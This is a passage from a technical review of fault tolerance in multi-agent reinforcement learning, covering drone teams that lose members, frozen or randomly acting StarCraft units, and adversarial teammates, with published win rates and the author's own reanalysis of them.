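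Losing a teammate also matters little in this task, because one drone can usually finish within the time limit, and the loss may not even slow the team down. In one test, a lone drone averaged 119 seconds and a pair averaged 149, counting failed missions as 500 seconds. Teams of three took 84.5 seconds when each drone could observe up to seven neighbours, but 47 seconds when it could observe only the nearest one. More information about teammates made these small teams slower, which suggests that the policy had not learned to coordinate them well.

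Those times are hard to reconcile with the failure tests. Based on these figures, an equal mix of team sizes from one to eight would average about 64 seconds, twice the 31 seconds reported for the policy trained without failures. Separate training runs or different test settings could explain the gap, but its size is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few seconds.

The most generous assumption is that the drones share their positions and the list of collected sensors over a radio link that never fails, and that a lost drone vanishes from the survivors' observations at once. A real team has to infer the loss. In *LAEI* (2026), a framework for controlling drone swarms, a mothership infers it from missing heartbeats, the regular signals a drone sends to report that it is working. If the mothership waited ten seconds before declaring a drone lost, about a third of a 31-second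 mission would pass. During that time, the survivors would leave the sensors near the lost drone for it to collect.

### Coverage, patrolling and plume tracing

*A Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Ramezani, Amiri Atashgah and Rezaee, 2024) studies coverage, a task in which drones with cameras must fly over every cell of a grid. The system is designed for Mars, and a ground vehicle coordinates the drones throughout the mission. In the failure test, one of three drones stopped after covering three cells, and the other two covered the rest.

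The researchers had trained the system for teams of two and of three, so the survivors switched to a configuration prepared for their number. This takes little extra training with three drones, but a team of eight that might shrink to one would need eight configurations. F-MADDPG avoids this by using a single policy. The test was also a single illustrated scenario, with no failure rate reported, and the drones had plenty of spare capacity. The 1,000 × 1,000 metre area used in many of the other tests has 25 cells, and a drone crosses one in 10 seconds. A single drone could therefore cover the area in a little over four minutes, out of a maximum flight time of 30.

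*Resilient Topology-Aware Coordination for Dynamic 3D UAV Networks under Node Failure* (Lai, 2026) studies four drones that act as flying mobile-phone masts alongside a fixed ground station. After a random drone fails, the others restore over 90% of the earlier coverage within 15 time steps. How impressive this is depends on how much coverage was left before the remaining drones moved. If the four drones served equal numbers of users and the ground station served the rest, losing one drone would leave at least 75%. The drones' movements would then account for about 15 percentage points, perhaps less. The ground station never fails in this model and keeps a permanent link to every drone.

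Lai reports that in dense urban scenarios, service was spread more fairly among users after the failure than before it. All the drones transmit on the same frequencies, so losing one reduces interference. This is another case where the full team did not make good use of its last member.

Lai attributes the poor resilience of ordinary networks to their fixed inputs and instead uses graph attention, in which each drone learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Lai also shuffles the order of the observations during training, so that the policy cannot tie a teammate's role to a particular slot. But Lamenza and colleagues succeeded with a fixed-slot network, which suggests that varied training matters more than the type of network, at least for simple tasks.

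The best-documented results on plume tracing, in which drones search for the sources of airborne pollution, are for teams without faults. Alarcon Granadeno, Chambers and Cleland-Huang (2025), in *Multi-source Plume Tracing via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained drones to find two sources in a three-dimensional grid. Their method found both in 95.97% of 10,000 test episodes, against 8% for random movement. Each drone's network uses the whole team's readings, so losing one drone would make every surviving drone's input incomplete.

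According to Lamenza and colleagues, a later version of this work removes that weakness with a recurrent network, which reads teammates' data one at a time and so accepts any number of them. The network was trained on teams of varying size, without failures during missions, and its tests included permanent losses and radio blackouts. F-MADDPG was trained the same way on a different task. Lamenza and colleagues do not report how well the network handled the losses, so it can't yet count as independent confirmation.

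They also describe a patrolling system by Tong, Harwood, Rodriguez and Sinnott (2026), again without figures for the losses. Its policy receives teammates' locations drawn on a map of fixed size, so a lost drone disappears from the map, but its critic still uses padding up to a maximum team size. The researchers tested it with drones failing and new ones joining later. During training they gave extra episodes to single drones, much as the 1/n rule does.

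In patrolling, the choice of score affects how bad a loss appears. *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (2024) presents a learned patrolling method for teams that lose members and have unreliable communications. It describes two common measures, the average idleness over m points,

ζ̄ = (1/m) Σᵥ ζ(v),

and the worst idleness, max ζ(v), where ζ(v) is the idleness time of point v, meaning the time it goes without a visit. If n drones share the points evenly and redivide them after a loss, the time between visits grows by a factor of n/(n − 1). That is 33% for a team of four and 14% for a team of eight. If the survivors instead keep to their old rounds, nobody visits the lost drone's points again, and the worst idleness rises by a second every second. The average also rises, but at first much more slowly, so the worst case is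 the better alarm.

A team can redivide the work without learning. *Attrition-Aware Adaptation for Multi-Agent Patrolling* (Goeckner, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a hand-written rule based on Voronoi partitioning, which assigns each point to the nearest agent. When an agent is lost, its neighbours' areas expand to fill the gap. The rule needs very little communication and has guaranteed performance bounds, and the researchers tested it in simulation and on physical robots. The mothership in *LAEI* also redivides the area by formula, then assigns the survivors to new positions to minimise their total travel distance.

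These rules are a tougher standard for learned policies than other learned policies are. Lamenza and colleagues compare F-MADDPG only with other networks trained by reinforcement learning, so their results show that it handles losses, but not whether it does so better than a simple rule that sends each surviving agent to the nearest unclaimed sensor.

### When the task needs several agents at once

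In all of these drone tasks, a single drone can complete any one piece of the work, such as collecting from a sensor, photographing a cell or visiting a point. Some tasks include work that one agent cannot do alone, and losing an agent can then make part of the mission impossible.

In Cohen and colleagues' block-pushing task, losing one of the three agents can halve the maximum reward, although they used the task without removing agents. The agents push blocks into a goal area. A small block needs one agent and is worth 1 point, a medium block needs two and is worth 2, and a large block needs all three and is worth 3. With one block of each size, the full team can earn 6 points, two agents can earn at most 3, and a single agent can earn only 1.

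The number of agents a mission requires also limits its success rate, and training cannot raise that limit. Suppose each of five drones has a 10% chance of being lost before the decisive moment, independently of the others. The mission is then still possible in the following share of cases, depending on how many drones it requires.

| Drones needed at once | Missions in which enough remain |
|---|---|
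| 1 | 99.999% |
| 3 | 99.1% |
| 4 | 91.9% |
| 5 | 59.0% |

F-MADDPG's success rate of around 99% corresponds to the first row. With the same policy quality and the same losses, a task in the last row would fail in four out of ten missions.

Training on varying team sizes should still help the survivors with the tasks that remain possible. Two agents that have trained as a pair can learn to leave the large block alone and push the others, whereas two survivors of a team that always trained as three might wait beside the large block for a partner that will never arrive. The survivors have to notice the loss in this task. In data harvesting they can often act correctly without noticing it, since any sensor with uncollected data is worth visiting.

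They also need to know how many teammates are left, but the averaging step in F-MADDPG and MA-POCA does not preserve that number. If two teammates had identical entries, the network's output would be the same as for one. In practice positions differ, so a network can often work out the number indirectly, but it would be easy to supply the number of working agents as an extra input.

Training with failures could also help teams with planned redundancy, even though it did not help in data harvesting. A team of five that needs three can lose two agents and still do the task, but only if the spare agents are close enough to take over. An ordinary reward does not encourage them to stay close, because without failures a spare agent is more useful elsewhere. One test would be to run the block-pushing task with four or five agents and random removals, once with failures in training and once with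 varying team sizes alone.

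## Teammates that freeze or act at random

A drone that freezes or flies erratically stays in the team, and its teammates may keep waiting for help it can't give. Much of the research on this kind of fault goes back to a formal model and a training method that Zhao and colleagues published in 2022.

### The Crashed Dec-POMDP

The model is called the Crashed Dec-POMDP, and it adds a crash rate α to the usual parts. At the start of an episode, each agent i independently draws a value cᵢ, which is 1 (crashed) with probability α and 0 otherwise. The draw holds for the whole episode. A crashed agent stands still or acts at random while the others follow their policies, and training searches for the joint policy with the highest reward averaged over all possible draws:

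J_α(π) = Σ_c α^|c| (1 − α)^(n − |c|) J(π | c).

Here |c| is the number of crashed agents, and J(π | c) is the expected total reward when exactly those agents have crashed. When the crash rate is low, the case with no crashes has much of the probability, so the healthy team's performance still strongly affects what the agents learn.

Ordinary training algorithms can handle this model, because the list of crashed agents can be treated as a hidden part of the state. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for faults that change from step to step in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They show that a team with tampered observations and actions has the same value as an ordinary team in a suitably altered environment.

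QMIX computes its training target, r + γ max Q_tot(s′, a′), as if every agent will choose its best action at the next step, but a crashed agent won't. If the training data record a crashed agent's random action as the agent's own choice, the target overestimates how well the damaged team will do. The programmer can avoid this by recording the action the policy proposed and letting the simulator override it.

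### A coach that sets the crash rate

A team that trains with too few crashes learns little about them, and one that trains with too many may never learn the task. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a "coach", a small program that chooses α during training. They compare three versions:

- a fixed rate of 1%, 5% or 10%;
- a rate that rises in a straight line from 0 to 10%;
- an adaptive rate, which depends on how well the team is doing.

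The adaptive coach checks the team's performance e under the current crash rate and compares it with a threshold β. It then updates the rate by

α ← α + ρ (I − α),

where I is 1 if e ≥ β and 0 otherwise, and ρ is a small step size. Take α = 0.10 and ρ = 0.003. A team that passes the check raises the rate by 0.0027, and one that fails it lowers the rate by only 0.0003. One pass thus cancels nine failures. On average the rate keeps rising until the share of passed checks has fallen to α itself, so the coach pushes the team to a level of difficulty where it usually misses the threshold.

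A re-sampling rule limits the number of crashes in any one episode. If more than n × α agents crash in a draw, the coach discards it and draws again. It keeps draws with fewer crashes so that the agents still practice on easier battles. Taken literally, the rule allows no crashes until α reaches 12.5% for a team of eight, or 33% for a team of three. The adaptive rate has no ceiling, so it can reach these values. Zhao and colleagues do not state how they round n × α, and with eight agents, rounding up or down makes a large difference.

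### Win rates on four maps

In the StarCraft tests, crashed units took random actions. Zhao and colleagues trained QMIX five times under each condition, for 2 million steps, and tested each trained team in 128 battles. The table gives average win rates as percentages.

| Map | Crash rate in testing | Plain QMIX | Fixed 1% | Fixed 10% | Rising | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 1% | 67.0 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
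| 3s_vs_5z | 10% | 56.9 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 79.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 1% | 85.3 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 10% | 43.6 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 48.0 | 51.7 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 1% | 94.1 | 86.9 | 90.0 | 94.1 | 94.2 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 10% | 71.6 | 65.6 | 78.0 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 1% | 88.6 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 10% | 68.6 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 66.6 | 71.3 |

These early results come from short training runs. Lee and colleagues trained for five times as long, so the absolute win rates here are mainly of historical interest.

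When the crash rate rises from 1% to 10%, plain QMIX loses about 42 points on 3s5z_vs_3s5z, and the adaptive coach recovers 8 of them. On 8m_vs_5z, where the team is stronger than it needs to be, QMIX loses 22 points and the coach recovers nearly 10.

Training with rare crashes can be worse than training with none. On 8m_vs_5z, training with a fixed 1% crash rate lowered the win rate at every crash rate tested, by 7 points at the lowest rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rare crashes act as noise on a map where plain QMIX already copes. With eight agents and a 1% rate, about 8% of training battles contain a crash, which may be enough to disturb learning but too few for agents to learn how to respond.

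The adaptive coach has the highest average in every row, though much of its advantage over a fixed 10% rate may come from tuning. At a 10% crash rate it leads by only 1 to 4 points. Zhao and colleagues tried 16 combinations of β and ρ and reported the best. On 3s_vs_5z they also published results for six other settings, and five of those did worse than the fixed 10% rate. Part of the lead also comes from re-sampling, without which the adaptive coach scored 71.6% on that map at a 10% crash rate, 3 points below the fixed rate.

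### Battles with a crash and battles without

Each of these win rates averages over battles with and without a crash. With eight agents and a 10% crash rate, at least one agent crashes in 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% of battles. The average therefore understates the damage a crash does.

Nobody published the two groups separately, but they can be estimated. Let w₀ be the win rate when no agent has crashed, and w_c the win rate when at least one has. The published average at crash rate α is then

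W(α) = (1 − α)ⁿ w₀ + [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] w_c.

Two crash rates give two equations for the two unknowns. For plain QMIX on 3s5z_vs_3s5z,

85.3 = 0.923 w₀ + 0.077 w_c and 43.6 = 0.430 w₀ + 0.570 w_c,

so w₀ ≈ 92 and w_c ≈ 7. The same calculation for all four maps gives these inferred win rates, in per cent:

| Map | QMIX, no crash | QMIX, crash | Adaptive coach, no crash | Adaptive coach, crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
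| 3s_vs_5z | 68 | 26 | 90 | 51 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 92 | 7 | 94 | 20 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 98 | 52 | 96 | 70 |
| 8s_vs_3s5z | 92 | 51 | 97 | 52 |

These are inferences from published averages, not measurements by Zhao and colleagues. The calculation assumes that units crash independently in the test battles. It also treats w_c as the same at both crash rates, although a third of the crash battles at the 10% rate involve two or more crashed units, compared with about one in thirty at the 1% rate. The second assumption has little effect, since the 7% would become about 9% if QMIX actually won 30% of its few crash battles at the 1% rate. As a check, the formula predicts all eight published results for a 5% crash rate to within about 2.5 points.

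Differences between training runs are a bigger concern, because they add an error of roughly 5 to 10 points to the 7%. The estimates for 3s_vs_5z are less reliable still, since a team of three has a crash in only 27% of battles even at the 10% crash rate.

By these estimates, a crash takes plain QMIX from winning nearly every battle on 3s5z_vs_3s5z to losing nearly every one. Under the random version of Lanchester's law, an evenly matched side with the same mix of losses would win about 27% of its battles, so lost strength alone does not seem to explain the drop. The coach roughly triples the win rate after a crash, but its team still loses four in five of those battles.

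The source of the coach's gains also varies by map. On 8m_vs_5z, they come entirely from battles with a crash. On 3s_vs_5z, about 70% of the 22-point gain at the 10% rate comes from battles without a crash, so crash training mostly improved the team's ordinary play there. On 8s_vs_3s5z, the coach appears to add nothing after a crash. This fits poorly with the illustrated battle on that map, in which crash-trained Stalkers won by kiting, although an error of 10 points either way could hide a real improvement.

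### Frozen and erratic teammates compared

Zhao and colleagues froze agents in their two-button example and made them act at random in StarCraft, so their results can't show which fault is worse. Lee and colleagues tested both faults on the same StarCraft maps. Their "Dis-1" test disables one randomly chosen unit for the whole battle. The unit stands still in the battles they illustrate, so this is a freeze, although they describe it as an absent teammate. Their "Rand." test has a 30% chance at each step of forcing one randomly chosen unit to take a random action. It also adds slight noise to one unit's observations at every step.

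The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The last column shows results for IBAL, the training method Lee and colleagues propose. IBAL trains QMIX while hiding two randomly chosen groups of agents from each other, and it sometimes replaces agents' actions with ones that have little connection to what the other group is doing.

| Map | Team size | QMIX, no fault | QMIX, scattered random actions | QMIX, one unit frozen | IBAL, one unit frozen |
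|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 96.0 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 3 | 99.2 | 61.2 | 5.2 | 93.5 |
| 2s3z | 5 | 97.6 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 81.7 |
| 8m | 8 | 92.8 | 83.0 | 13.3 | 87.0 |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 98.8 | 84.7 | 80.8 | 99.0 |
| MMM | 10 | 98.6 | 81.3 | 51.0 | 92.7 |

Freezing did more damage than random actions on every map, but the two tests disrupt very different shares of the team's actions. On 8m, the random test replaces 3.75% of the team's actions, spread across all eight Marines, so each Marine still functions almost normally. Freezing one Marine affects 12.5% of the team's actions, all from one position in the line. In a fair comparison, the same unit in the same trained team would either freeze or act at random for the whole battle.

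In StarCraft, such a test might well show that freezing is worse than acting at random. A living unit can move in four directions, stop, or attack any enemy in range, so a Marine on 8m with all eight enemies in range has 13 possible actions, 8 of which are attacks. If it picks at random, it shoots about 60% of the time, though seldom at the target its teammates have chosen. This only helps if the unit wanders into range. In Traffic Junction, acting at random could easily be worse than freezing, since a car that brakes and drives at random may cause collisions that a parked car would not.

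Scattered random actions do less harm where mistakes are easy to undo. In Level-Based Foraging, the same random test lowered plain QMIX's success rate by only 3 to 6 points with teams of 5, 10 and 15 agents. An agent that takes a wrong step there can usually step back. In StarCraft, the random test also hurt MAPPO, which fell from 98.5% to 76.6% on 8m, a larger drop than QMIX's.

The last column of the table matters more than the comparison between faults. On 8m, seven working Marines and one frozen one can beat eight enemy Marines 87% of the time, so at least 74 points of the gap between the two methods come from how the agents trained. On 3m, no method that Lee and colleagues tried won more than 25% of battles with one unit frozen, possibly because two working Marines are too few to beat three reliably.

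It is less certain how IBAL achieves this. In one illustrated battle on 8m, damaged Marines fall back while a healthier one holds the front, and the survivors then concentrate their fire on a single enemy. That would be good play with or without a frozen teammate. The IBAL team may have become better at fighting in general, which would not show up in a win rate already close to 100%. Another test fits this explanation. When Lee and colleagues cut every allied unit's starting health by 10%, plain QMIX's win rate on 8m fell to 54.3%, while IBAL's was still 92.3%.

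With two frozen units, no method could win on the four maps with eight agents or fewer. On the larger maps, plain QMIX won 35.4% of battles on 1c3s5z, compared with 71.0% for IBAL, and 1.0% on MMM, compared with 58.1% for IBAL. Averaging over randomly chosen units can hide how much the result depends on which unit freezes. On MMM, one of the ten units is a Medivac, which heals the others, so freezing one unit at random removes all the team's healing in one battle in ten.

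### Results on SMACv2

All the StarCraft results above come from the original SMAC, where teams can win some maps by memorising a sequence of actions. Lee and colleagues repeated the random-action test on SMACv2, with five units a side, for each of the game's three armies.

| Army | QMIX, no fault | QMIX, random test | IBAL, no fault | IBAL, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 60.9 | 55.6 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
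| Zerg | 45.3 | 24.7 | 51.6 | 46.9 |
| Protoss | 54.7 | 37.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 |

Plain QMIX lost between 5 and 21 points, and IBAL lost between 2 and 6. Small differences here mean little. A version of QMIX trained with random actions scored higher with faults than without them on two of the three armies (for Protoss, 65.6% with faults and 59.4% without), almost certainly by chance.

Lee and colleagues did not freeze any units on SMACv2. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also reports results under the name SMACv2, but its maps (3m, 8m and 2s3z) come from the original benchmark. Its faults are random or worst-case actions, and its main results are total rewards. The evidence that a frozen teammate causes large losses therefore still comes only from maps with fixed armies.

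### Faults that begin during training

The studies so far train a team first and test it afterwards, but an agent can also break down while its teammates are still learning. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2024), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Resilient Swarms Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in Lumberjacks, a grid world where six agents cut down trees. A tree's level is the number of agents that must be there together to cut it. Every felled tree earns 5 points per agent, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

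They trained QMIX for 2 million steps in three ways: with no faults, with one agent acting at random between steps 800,000 and 1 million, and with two agents acting at random between steps 800,000 and 1.5 million. They then ran 100 test episodes, with agents acting at random in the second half.

The team trained without faults lost much of its reward when one agent failed in testing. The team trained with one fault did better after the failure and just as well before it, even though its faulty agent had recovered a million steps before training ended. With two failures in testing, the team trained without faults and the team trained with two faults both did badly, and the fault-trained team seemed slightly more affected.

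Pina and colleagues conclude that two faults during training confuse the agents. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because the double fault also lasted three and a half times as long and left the team half as many steps to recover. Having two agents fail for 200,000 steps would have been a better comparison. Two failures also leave only four reliable agents, which makes any tree of level 5 or 6 nearly impossible to cut down.

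Pina and colleagues then replaced QMIX with independent learners, which each fit their own Q-values to the team reward with no mixing network to combine them. Training rewards no longer dropped sharply when one or two agents failed. The researchers attribute the difference to the mixing network, whose estimate of the team's value gets worse when some of the actions feeding into it are random.

That is plausible, but the independent learners also earned far lower rewards throughout. Agents that have barely learned to meet at the same tree lose little reward when one of them stops coming. The published curves for these learners also cover only training, so they do not show how a fully trained team would handle a new fault. The result justifies studying the mixing network more closely, but it is weak evidence for abandoning it.

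### Messages from a malfunctioning agent

Communication might help a team work around a broken member more easily. Pina and De Silva (2025), in *Exploring Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Agent Malfunction*, tested this in a smaller version of Lumberjacks with 4 agents and 12 trees. They trained VDN and independent learners, each with and without messages. In the versions with messages, a separate network turned each agent's observation into ten numbers and sent them to all its teammates at every step. One agent began acting at random after 500,000 training steps and either recovered at 800,000 steps or never recovered.

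Rewards fell abruptly for all four methods when the fault began. When the agent recovered, the teams with messages returned to their earlier rewards faster, and VDN with messages reached the highest reward. When it did not recover, no method regained its earlier reward, although the teams with messages had slightly higher rewards.

Pina and De Silva compared the agents' messages after training and found that those of the three healthy agents were similar, while the broken agent's were very different. The broken agent's messages differed largely because it had wandered away from the others. Only its actions are random in this set-up, and its messages still describe what it observes. Pina and De Silva think the healthy agents were misled by trusting the broken one, but its messages give them accurate information about where it is. They just get no warning that it won't help.

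Lost capacity probably explains some of the lasting drop. Tree levels run from 1 to 4, so if all levels are equally common, a quarter of the trees need all four agents. The team can cut those only when the broken agent happens to move into the right cell. Training a team of three from the start would show how much reward was still available.

In a final test, Pina and De Silva also scrambled the messages. VDN still learned the task when the broken agent recovered, which they take as a sign that the agents can ignore misleading messages. But the scrambling was an inverse discrete cosine transform, a fixed formula that mixes the ten numbers without destroying any information. A neural network can learn to undo it, so the agents may have kept reading the messages instead of ignoring them. Adding random noise or deleting messages at random would have been a harder test.

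## How much damage one adversarial teammate can do

A broken drone may drift, spin or fly home early, and an enemy who captures one can make it do anything it is physically capable of. Researchers can't test all of these behaviours, so they search for the worst thing a single teammate could do. The harm from that behaviour is an upper limit on the harm from any other.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, call a team's score in that worst case its security value. Records of missions with a faulty member are not enough to determine it. Sun and Wang prove this with two one-step problems that produce identical records under the same attack. A learner that does as well as possible judged by those records can still keep falling short of the best achievable guarantee in at least one of the two problems. Similarly,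 if every faulty drone on record has hovered, the records show nothing about a drone that flies into its teammates. Finding the worst case takes a deliberate search, usually in a simulator.

A team's score under normal conditions can't replace testing it with an adversarial teammate. In the 2025 study by Li and colleagues, teams that cooperated better also coped better with mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

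### One Stalker turned against its team

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tested a QMIX team on the SMAC map 2s3z, where two Stalkers and three Zealots face an identical force. Their attack altered one Stalker's observations to make it choose harmful actions, while the other four units followed their trained policies. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate from 98.9% to 0%.

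The Stalker's network took in 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the attack changed them by a total of 8.3 on average, about the same as moving four of them from one end of their range to the other. The attacker also needed access to the network's internal parameters.

Lin and colleagues then controlled the Stalker's actions directly, which allows a comparison of random and hostile behaviour by the same unit in the same team. They ran 500 battles for each behaviour.

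| Behaviour of the one Stalker | Average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Action with the lowest team Q-value | 10.58 | 1.4% |
| Action with the lowest Q-value of its own | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned worst-case policy | 9.39 | 0% |

Misleading the Stalker through its observations did almost exactly as much harm as controlling it directly. The team Q-value poorly predicted which action would do the most harm, because QMIX learns it assuming that every agent will act well.

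Let J₀ be the score with a healthy agent, J_r the score with a random one and J_w the score with the worst one found. The share of the damage that comes from intent is then

(J_r − J_w) / (J₀ − J_w).

This gives (11.10 − 9.39) / (20 − 9.39) ≈ 16% for reward and about 3% for the win rate. A Stalker choosing actions at random would therefore have caused about five-sixths of the loss in reward and nearly all of the drop in win rate.

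These shares would probably be higher for a team with more strength to spare. Random actions had already cut this team's win rate to 3.4%, so hostile actions could lower it only slightly further. Lee and colleagues' plain QMIX team won no battles on this map with one unit frozen, so a hostile unit could not have lowered its win rate at all.

The learned adversary also behaved much like an absent teammate. It walked away at the start and hid until the others were nearly beaten, then approached the enemy and usually died. Lin and colleagues occasionally observed it luring teammates along, but most of the harm seems to have come from its absence from the fight.

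Later searches have found more damaging attacks. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on the same map, with QMIX and one misled Stalker. Averaged over ten random seeds, its method reduced both reward and win rate more than several earlier methods did.

### Random noise and aimed errors in the sensors

Whether an error is deliberate or random matters much more when the fault is in an agent's sensors. In *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Liu (2023) changed the observations of one agent at a time by at most 0.1 per reading. They compared random noise with two kinds of deliberate error. One misled a randomly chosen agent into departing from its usual action. The other, their own method RTCA, searched at each time step for the agent and action that would hurt the team most.

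The table gives win rates in per cent with one agent affected at each step.

| Map and algorithm | No fault | Random noise | Aimed error, random agent | Aimed error, chosen agent (RTCA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m, QMIX | 97 | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| 8m, VDN | 100 | 100 | 68 | 68 |
| 2s3z, QMIX | 97 | 100 | 65 | 52 |
| 2s3z, VDN | 90 | 94 | 45 | 52 |
| 3s5z, QMIX | 90 | 94 | 65 | 32 |
| 3s5z, VDN | 84 | 74 | 42 | 6 |
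| 3s6z, QMIX | 90 | 90 | 61 | 35 |

Random noise had almost no effect, so nearly all of the damage in the last two columns comes from the attacks being targeted. With two agents affected on 3s5z, QMIX still won 94% of battles under random noise but none under RTCA.

The results differ from those of the Stalker experiment because a random action usually replaces a good decision with a bad one, while random noise of this size in the input seldom changes the decision. An agent's best action usually scores far enough above the next best that the noise doesn't change which one ranks first. An aimed error shifts the readings in a direction chosen to change the decision.

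The total size of the changes is a poor measure of how strong a sensor attack is. RTCA can change each of 96 readings by up to 0.1, for a combined change of up to 9.6, slightly more than the average of 8.3 in Lin and colleagues' earlier attack. Yet QMIX won 52% of its battles on 2s3z under RTCA and none under the earlier attack. One likely reason is that the earlier attack stayed on the same Stalker for the whole battle, so that unit never got back to fighting, while RTCA moved from agent to agent, letting each return to its normal role. The earlier attack could also concentrate its changes on a few readings.

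### Which agent matters most

RTCA had the largest advantage over choosing an agent at random on the maps with mixed armies. On 3s5z, it cut QMIX's win rate to 32%, compared with 65% when the affected agent was random. On 8m, where every unit is a Marine, the gap was six points for QMIX and zero for VDN. Zhou and Liu tested each condition in 32 battles, so a six-point gap is only two battles. The 33-point gap on 3s5z is too large to be explained by chance in the battles alone.

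The choice of agent does not account for the whole 33 points, because RTCA also chooses actions that hurt the team, whereas the simpler method only makes the agent depart from its usual action. Another method, PAAD, selects harmful actions but attacks random agents. It left QMIX at 65% on 3s5z, no lower than the simpler method did, which suggests that the choice of agent is what matters there. However, PAAD was trained with every agent under attack at once, which may have prepared it poorly for attacking only one.

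Zhou and Liu define a critical agent by its effect on the team at one time step, so the critical agent can change from a Stalker to a Zealot within seconds. Their win rates don't show which type of unit was critical more often. To decide which drone to protect for a whole mission, a commander would need an experiment in which each drone in turn is the adversary from start to finish.

Newer work also finds that the choice of target matters more when there are few targets. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two attacks in StarCraft, a warehouse task and Level-Based Foraging: one chooses its targets selectively and the other picks them at random. On some tasks, the random attack did more damage when it hit the whole team, but the selective attack overtook it as the number of targets fell. The selective attack remained strong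 when it hit at least half of the agents.

Adding adversaries does not always increase the harm each one does. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies selfish teammates, which pursue their own reward rather than trying to reduce the team's. In teams of six already trained against such defectors, a lone defector exploited the others most. Groups of two or more gained almost nothing, because fewer cooperating agents remained to exploit. These results measure only what defectors gained at the others' expense, so the team's total reward could still have fallen as the number of defectors grew.

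### Ten loyal Marines and a traitor

It is harder to tell whether an adversary does damage by withdrawing its own help or by disrupting what its teammates do. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes a useful test in its MARLSafe suite, in which a "traitor" policy trained to minimise the team's reward controls one agent while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

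| Map | Algorithm | Win rate, no traitor | Win rate, one traitor | Enemies killed, one traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.9% | 0% | 1.3 of 5 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 2.1 of 5 |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% | 6.3% | 4.8 of 11 |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% | 0% | 6.3 of 11 |

On 2s3z the QMIX team killed barely a quarter of the enemy but still earned a reward of 10.1 out of 20, because SMAC also rewards damage dealt during the battle. The fall from 20 to 9.4 in the earlier Stalker experiment therefore understates how badly the team lost.

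Guo and colleagues built the map 11m, on which 11 Marines fight 11, from the standard map 10m_vs_11m. On the standard map, ten trained Marines beat 11 almost every time. On 11m, with a traitor as the eleventh Marine, the ten loyal Marines lost nearly every battle. Since ten Marines are enough to win, the loss of one Marine's strength explains almost none of the drop in win rate.

The traitor's hostility may not explain all of the remaining loss. The loyal Marines had trained as a team of 11, and teams with ordinary training cope badly even when a teammate fails passively. On 8m, Lee and colleagues' QMIX team won only 13% of its battles with one Marine frozen. Freezing the traitor on 11m would show how much of the loss was due to its hostility. Guo and colleagues describe battles in which the traitor hid behind the team while the others fought. They conclude that its behaviour also affected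 its teammates' decisions, but they do not measure that effect separately.

The traitor in MARLSafe is always the first agent on the list, which is a Stalker on 2s3z. The suite therefore doesn't test whether a hostile Zealot would do more or less damage.

### Leading teammates into bad decisions

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) trains an adversary to influence its teammates. The adversary controls only its own actions. It cannot alter any agent's observations, has no access to the other agents' networks and does not choose which agent it controls. During training it earns extra reward for moving its teammates towards actions that are bad for the team, and a second agent learns which actions those are.

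The influence has to run one way, from the adversary to its teammates. A standard measure of how closely two agents' actions are linked also rises when the adversary adapts to its teammates, which does no damage. On one simulated running robot, an adversary trained with this two-way measure did less damage than one that ignored influence.

The researchers compared their method with four others on teams trained with MAPPO, using six StarCraft battles and six tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot. Their method did the most damage in 10 of the 12.

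On 10m_vs_11m, they describe two ways the victims' play got worse. Some Marines took a longer route and arrived late, so the team met the enemy in two groups. The Marines also stopped concentrating their fire on the same enemy.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of how much late arrival can weaken a team. Nine loyal Marines that arrive together have a strength of 9² = 81. If five arrive first and the other four arrive only after those five are dead, the total is 5² + 4² = 41, about half as much. With the smaller exponent of 1.56 that fitted simulated StarCraft battles, the loss is about a third. No Marine has left the team or malfunctioned, so a count of failed agents would not reflect this damage.

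Li, Guo and colleagues also ran the attack on real robots, which they believe nobody had done before with an adversarial policy. Ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots started scattered across an indoor arena and had to gather in one place. One was the adversary, and its score was the distance between the robots. The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, then tested each attack ten times on the real robots.

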